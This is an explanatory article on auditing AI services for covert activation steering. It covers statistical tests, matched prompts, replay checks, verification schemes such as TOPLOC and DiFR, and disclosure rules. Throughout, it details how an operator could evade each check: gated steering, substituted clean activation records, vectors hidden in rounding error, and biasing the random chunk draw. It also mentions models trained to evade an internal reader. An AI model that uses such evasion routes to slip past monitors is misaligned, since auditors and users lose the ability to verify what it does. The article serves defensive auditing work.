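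The theorem also does not help an auditor who sees only text, because a prompt can produce similar behaviour through different activations. When Mishra and colleagues put 32 or 64 examples of harmful answers before a harmful request, a Llama model often complied, as it did under steering, even though its activations moved further from the steered ones.

### When the trace is missing

All these methods need genuine activations, but the operator under suspicion controls the software that records them. The operator could record the stream just before adding the vector, or rerun the prompt without steering and hand over those activations instead. Neither a matched filter nor a probe can detect steering in a clean recording, so the auditor needs independent assurance that the recorded activations are the ones that produced the reply.

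While the gate is closed, steering leaves no trace even in an accurate recording of the model's activations, so the auditor still has to find prompts that open it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which concerns backdoors in a model's weights, uses a clean public model for comparison and about 10,000 ordinary prompts that are unlikely to contain the trigger. It also needs a larger set of test prompts, which probably includes some close to the trigger.

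A gate that never closes completely leaves a trace on unrelated prompts. If it lets through 5% of the steering, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to 5% of its full value, and a matched filter needs 400 times as many runs to detect the steering. Subtracting the activations computed from the weight file from those of the running model could reveal the trace in a single run, if the trace is larger than the rounding differences.

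An operator who can retrain the model might try to remove the trace. But when researchers trained fine-tuned models to evade an internal reader, the models also lost some of the behaviour this training was meant to conceal.

Finally, a detector needs examples of unsteered runs. As with output tests, a baseline recorded while the operator was already steering hides the steering. Its average is μ + αv instead of μ, so subtracting it also removes αv. The auditor has to get the baseline from a model the operator could not have steered, such as a copy of the weights running on the auditor's own machines.

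## What can auditors do beyond sampling at random?

Random prompts rarely reach a narrow trigger topic, and a test of activations depends on the quality of the recording the operator provides. Auditors can also choose topics deliberately, compare the service with a copy that someone else runs, collect reports from users, or inspect the serving system. The most powerful of these methods need the operator's cooperation, so what auditors can do depends partly on what rules and commitments require operators to disclose.

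### Testing a list of likely topics

An operator who slants answers usually wants something, so an auditor can list subjects where slanted answers would benefit somebody, such as the operator's products, its rivals, elections, lawsuits and pending regulation. For each subject, the auditor writes matched prompts that differ only in one name, such as "Is Acme's dishwasher reliable?" and "Is Brill's dishwasher reliable?" If the model answers "yes" much more often for Acme, the auditor has found a slant.

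Matching cancels whatever affects both prompts, such as the wording or a general tendency to say yes, but it also cancels any steering that affects both. For example, an always-on push towards agreeing with the user would raise both answers and leave the gap between them unchanged. Matched prompts are therefore useful for finding steering that favours someone in particular, whether it is always on or gated.

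A gap between two names does not prove steering either, because Acme's dishwashers may be better or the training data may contain more praise of them. The auditor also needs to know the size of the gap in a reference copy of the model, or in the same model earlier.

Suppose the auditor has 200 topics and wants to detect a shift from 50% to 55% on any one of them. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%, the auditor divides the usual 5% threshold by 200. For 80% power, the shifted average must then lie 3.48 + 0.84 standard deviations above the baseline, which gives

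n ≈ (3.48 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,870

prompts per topic, or 374,000 in all. Blind sampling needed about 2 million to find the same shift when the gate opened on 0.03% of traffic, even with only one topic to test.

| What the auditor is looking for | Answers per topic | Answers for 200 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point shift from a known baseline | 1,870 | 374,000 |
| Five-point gap between two names, both measured by sampling | 7,480 | 1.5 million |
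| Push from 50% to 99%, known baseline | 12 | 2,400 |

Testing in two rounds takes fewer prompts. The first round uses about 720 prompts per topic and a 5% threshold. It detects a real shift 85% of the time and also flags about ten clean topics. The second round uses about 1,780 fresh prompts on each flagged topic and removes nearly all the false alarms. Together, the two rounds take about 163,000 prompts and still detect the shift about 80% of the time.

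Gate errors increase the number of prompts an audit needs. If a gate misses a fifth of the prompts on its topic, the average shift falls from five points to four, and the single-round test needs about 2,920 prompts per topic instead of 1,870.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. At the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues used, asking 374,000 questions of 50 tokens each would cost about $60 with one-token answers and about $2,300 with 500-token answers.

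The main weakness of this method is that the list may omit the trigger topic, in which case the auditor learns nothing from the prompts unless the gate opens by mistake. An auditor who thinks the list has a 60% chance of including the topic has only a 48% chance of detecting the shift. It therefore makes sense to use a long list. Doubling it to 400 topics more than doubles the total number of prompts, but raises the number per topic only from 1,870 to about 2,030.

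Some topics are also hard to turn into yes/no questions. A list of topics based on commercial rivalry would probably have included frontier model development, the target of Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5. But the safeguard made answers less useful, so an auditor would have had to grade engineering work to notice it.

### Comparing with a copy that someone else runs

With open weights, the auditor can run the model independently and calculate the probability of each answer instead of estimating it. This provides the missing baseline, so a test that compares two names no longer has to sample answers for both. It also shows whether a slant was already in the weights.

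An auditor without the hardware can use another company's service as the reference. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that identifies models from the distribution of their one-token answers, based on 165 models on OpenRouter. With all 40 probes, its equal error rate is 7.3%, meaning that false alarms and missed impostors each occur 7.3% of the time at the threshold where they are equally common. With eight probes, or about a hundred queries, the rate stays below 11%. The test is meant to tell one model from another, so it would probably miss weak steering of the same model.

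*CoRun* (2026) describes a way of serving models that removes the effect of batching, one source of noise in such comparisons. In a test on three models, all 32 prompts gave identical tokens and logprobs whether the software processed them alone or in a batch of 32. If the operator and the auditor both used such a system on matching hardware, even very weak always-on steering could show up as a difference in logprobs. Conditional steering would still leave the logprobs identical while its gate was shut, so the auditor would have to combine the comparison with a topic list.

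Auditors rarely have an independent copy of a closed model. Zhang and colleagues audited resellers by comparing them with the official services, but this method cannot audit the official service itself. Some closed models are also available through cloud platforms such as Azure, so auditors could compare that version with the official one. A difference would be worth investigating, but agreement would be only weak evidence against steering, because the developer could supply the same steered software to both services.

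Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their audit, because doing so could have changed how the services behaved. An auditor looking for covert steering has the same reason not to contact the provider.

### What users can and cannot report

Real users ask about things no auditor would think to list. If a gate opens on 0.03% of a billion requests, 300,000 replies come from the steered model. Users noticed the changes to Grok this way, without using statistics.

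Weak steering is much less likely to be caught, because it would change few replies and those may all look normal. Steering that is always on is even harder to notice, because every user gets the same slant and nobody has an unslanted answer to compare it with.

The number of complaints about a topic is also a poor measure of bias. Suppose users flag one ordinary answer in 10,000 as suspicious. A topic with 10 million requests would then get 1,000 complaints even without steering, while a topic with 10,000 requests would get one. To interpret the complaints, an auditor needs the number of requests on each topic, which usually only the operator knows. People also complain more about controversial subjects, and even more after press coverage.

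Complaints are more useful as a source of topics to test. If they point to ten topics, the auditor needs about 1,170 fresh prompts on each, or 11,700 in all, to test for a five-point shift. The prompts have to be fresh because users selected the original replies for looking bad.

Another option is to recruit users instead of waiting for them to complain. If 5,000 volunteers split the 374,000 prompts for the 200-topic test, each would send about 75 from a personal account, which would make it harder for an operator to recognise the audit and switch the steering off. Assigning the prompts at random would remove the bias in what people choose to report. Volunteers could also donate whole conversations, including the long histories and private codebases that an outsider cannot imitate, although many would refuse for privacy reasons.

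### Reading the configuration and the code

Unlike any test of replies, inspecting the serving software works just as well when the steering is weak or rarely triggered. In a configuration file like that of the vLLM plug-in, a reviewer can find a tiny steering strength as easily as a large one. The reviewer can also read the code for a gate even if no test prompt would ever open it.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what an operator must record for someone else to reproduce a reply exactly. The list includes the version or hash of the weights (a hash is a short code that changes if the file does), the chat template, the software versions, the hardware, the numerical precision, the batching rules and the state of the random-number generator. It has no separate entry for edits to activations, so an auditor looking for steering should add one, as well as an entry for any settings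 that vary by request or account.

Auditors may find it difficult to establish that the files they review are the ones that serve the public. An operator could show them a version without steering, or an employee could add a steering vector after the review. The software's change history may reveal a later addition, but only if the employee could not edit that history too. Activation logs have the same weakness. Auditors therefore need some way to verify that an individual reply came from the approved model.

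### Checking that a reply came from the claimed model

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a check of this kind. While the model writes, the provider's software takes the output of the last layer once every 32 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, this is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The software picks the 128 largest in absolute value and packs their positions and values into a 258-byte record sent with the reply.

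The auditor then feeds the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model. This takes a single pass, which is much faster than generating the reply token by token. The pass produces a second set of large numbers, which the auditor compares with the record. A computer stores each number as a power of two and a multiplier. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 powers differ, or if the multipliers differ too much.

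The limits allow for ordinary differences between machines. Across several graphics cards and software versions, honest runs differed in at most 28 powers. Replies from the wrong model differed in at least 125, and replies written under a hidden system prompt differed in at least 67. In these tests, the check flagged no honest runs and missed no replies from a wrong model or hidden prompt.

Two of the hidden prompts were topic-specific. One told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement in answers about health, and the other told it to avoid discussing homelessness and poverty. TOPLOC caught both every time, although most of the test questions were presumably unrelated to these subjects. A hidden prompt is part of the model's input on every request, so it changes the activations regardless of topic. Conditional steering doesn't change the activations while its gate is shut, so TOPLOC could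 not detect it on those requests.

A small always-on vector could also pass the check. The number format the team used has 128 steps between one power of two and the next, and the check allows an average difference of ten steps. A vector that changed the largest numbers by 3% would move them by only about four to eight steps. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that subtle changes, such as minor edits to a prompt, are much harder to detect than a different model.

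Even strong steering can escape detection if the operator supplies an activation record from an unsteered run. *DiFR* points out that such records show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. Having to run the real model as well deters a provider who substitutes a cheap model to save money, because the extra run uses up the saving, but it does not deter an operator who steers the model.

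*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how TOPLOC is used in practice to check the work of untrusted computers that help train a model. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating the replies, and the computers' operators do not know which batches will be checked. Such surprise checks make cheating risky when it affects most batches, but they are less likely to catch steering that is rarely switched on.

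### Replaying the random choices

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, checks the chosen tokens instead of a record of activations. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number, generated from a seed, to each logit and taking the largest total. An auditor with the weights and the seed can therefore calculate which token the unsteered model would have chosen.

Suppose "yes" and "no" have equal logits, and the seed adds 0.3 to "yes" and 0.4 to "no". The unsteered model has to choose "no". If steering raises the logit of "yes" by 0.2, the model chooses "yes", and the auditor sees a mismatch.

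That push raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 55%, so it changes one answer in 20, and the auditor can identify each changed answer. Hardware noise also causes mismatches, but more than 98% of tokens matched in the *DiFR* experiments. If chance mismatches occurred on 2% of these answers, the auditor would need about 80 answers to detect the push, compared with 620 when counting "yes" answers. For a push from 50% to 50.5%, the auditor would need about 5,200 answers instead of about 62,000.

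These are calculations. The main experiments in *DiFR* tested compressed models, wrong seeds, changed temperatures and sampling bugs. Token-DiFR detected weights compressed to four bits with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. Detecting subtler compression of the model's stored intermediate results took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method did worse when the baseline included several types of hardware, and for one model it then could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. A weak steering vector might be hard to detect under those conditions too.

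*DiFR* also tests a simpler method that needs no seed, which measures how unlikely the reply's tokens are, on average, under the unsteered model. An operator can defeat this method by adjusting the temperature until the average looks normal, but that does not work against Token-DiFR, because the auditor checks each token separately.

Replay finds no mismatch while a gate is shut, but it lets the auditor look for open gates in replies that real users received, which is better than inventing prompts. If the gate opens on 0.03% of those replies, a random sample of 10,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one steered reply, and strong steering should cause many mismatches within that reply. At 300 tokens each, the sample comes to 3 million tokens, and *DiFR* puts the cost of generating tokens at a few dollars per million.

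The harder part is getting the weights, the seeds and a complete record of what users received. An operator who compiled the record could leave out the steered replies, so some users would have to keep their own copies. At a temperature of zero the auditor needs no seed, and anyone can already run the check on a service that offers an open model. But a dishonest operator could switch off the steering whenever a request sets the temperature to zero.

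### Checks that keep the weights secret

Companies that sell closed models will not give auditors the weights, but auditors can check a calculation without seeing all of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs a program the provider cannot alter and signs a statement of which program it ran.

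The provider divides the model into blocks of layers and stores the activations that pass between them. It sends hashes of these activations to the customer, so it cannot change them later. The customer then picks a block, and the protected hardware recalculates that block's output and reports whether it matches the stored activations.

A steering vector added at one layer makes one block's result wrong. The later blocks still match, because they correctly process the altered stream. In a model with 32 layers in blocks of four, a check of one random block on a steered request would find the vector one time in eight. Finding an always-on vector with 95% probability would take about 23 checks, if the vector is large enough to exceed the rounding error. Finding one behind a gate that opens on 0.03% of requests would take about 80,000 checks.

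Rounding could hide a small steering vector. Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest activation changes that would alter a model's output. With a common 16-bit number format, many of these changes were close to or within the range of ordinary rounding differences. A 32-bit format reduced those differences by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, so even the smallest harmful change stood out. The team adds that an attacker would rarely have time to calculate such a change during a live request. This limit matters less for steering because an operator can prepare the vector in advance, though a vector that has to work on every prompt would probably need to be larger.

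Cryptographic proofs make a small steering vector much harder to hide, but they are extremely slow. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divide a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks. The provider commits to the activations between chunks before a random draw determines which chunks it must prove. In their test, the provider proved five chunks in 1,259 seconds, and the verifier checked the proof in 46 seconds without the weights.

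Two of the five chunks proved in each audit are always the first and last, so a single altered chunk elsewhere has a 3 in 161 chance of being included. A 95% chance of catching it takes 160 audits. If a gate steers only 0.03% of requests, that rises to about 536,000 audits, or 21 years of proving on that machine. The random draw of chunks must also come from outside the provider. Otherwise, the provider can try different commitments until the draw misses the altered chunk. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took only 12.5 milliseconds.

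Lim and Yong's proofs cover only a simplified, whole-number version of the model. In tests on TinyLlama, a smaller model, this version and the ordinary one had the same most likely next token about 85% of the time. A valid proof therefore does not establish that an ordinary commercial service is unsteered.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes a check that takes less computation and might also reveal what a vector is for. The provider commits to the 32 strongest sparse-autoencoder features at each token, measured at one published layer, before the auditor chooses which tokens to inspect. The check rejected all 17 substitute or altered models tested and slowed the service by at most 2.1%. If an operator steered before the published layer, the inspected features might include the concept behind the vector. Steering after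 that layer would leave the features unchanged, and the operator could again supply features from an unsteered run.

*TensorCommitments* (2026) lists altered activations among the attacks its verification method should withstand. More work of this kind would help, because a method that detects a substituted model may not detect a small steering vector.

Customers cannot use most of these checks on their own. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 defences for AI services. The ten cryptographic or hardware mechanisms that protect against the provider all need the provider's cooperation. Model equality testing, the comparison of text samples described earlier, is the only defence in the review that lets customers test what a provider serves.

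Whether steering counts as a violation also depends on the standard the provider promises to meet. Zhou and colleagues define an honest service as one whose replies stay within a set distance of the contracted model's replies on every input. Strong conditional steering violates this definition even if it acts on only one prompt in a million, while weak steering applied to every prompt can satisfy it if the permitted distance is large enough.

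### What companies must disclose

The newest commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it as voluntary, with no new regulatory requirements. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), says President Trump called the approach "self-policing".

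According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by that January date.

Auditors working under the White House's AI accord could be the first outsiders with a regular chance to look for covert steering, but the accord does not assign them that task. Their job, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A hidden safeguard that weakens certain answers could pass that assessment, because it would be doing what the company intended.

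Under the accord, companies promise auditors very little access. None of the four commitments mentions weights, activations, serving code or records of real conversations, and none requires a company to tell users when it changes a model's behaviour at run time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the document names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore negotiate its own terms, at least until the signatories agree on shared standards. An auditor who wants to rule out steering should insist on access to the serving configuration and the right to replay a random sample of real traffic.

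None of the duties that Zhou and colleagues describe in the EU AI Act includes telling users about a change to a model's activations. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, to test them against attacks and keep them secure. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand tampering such as poisoned training data, and Article 50 requires machine-readable labels on AI-generated content.

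Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU Act, Chinese rules and American guidance, and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model processed a request. They propose that providers log the model, configuration and policy behind each output, and disclose the logs to customers and regulators in a form that protects privacy. If the logged configuration had to include every edit to the activations, a company would have to falsify its logs to hide steering.
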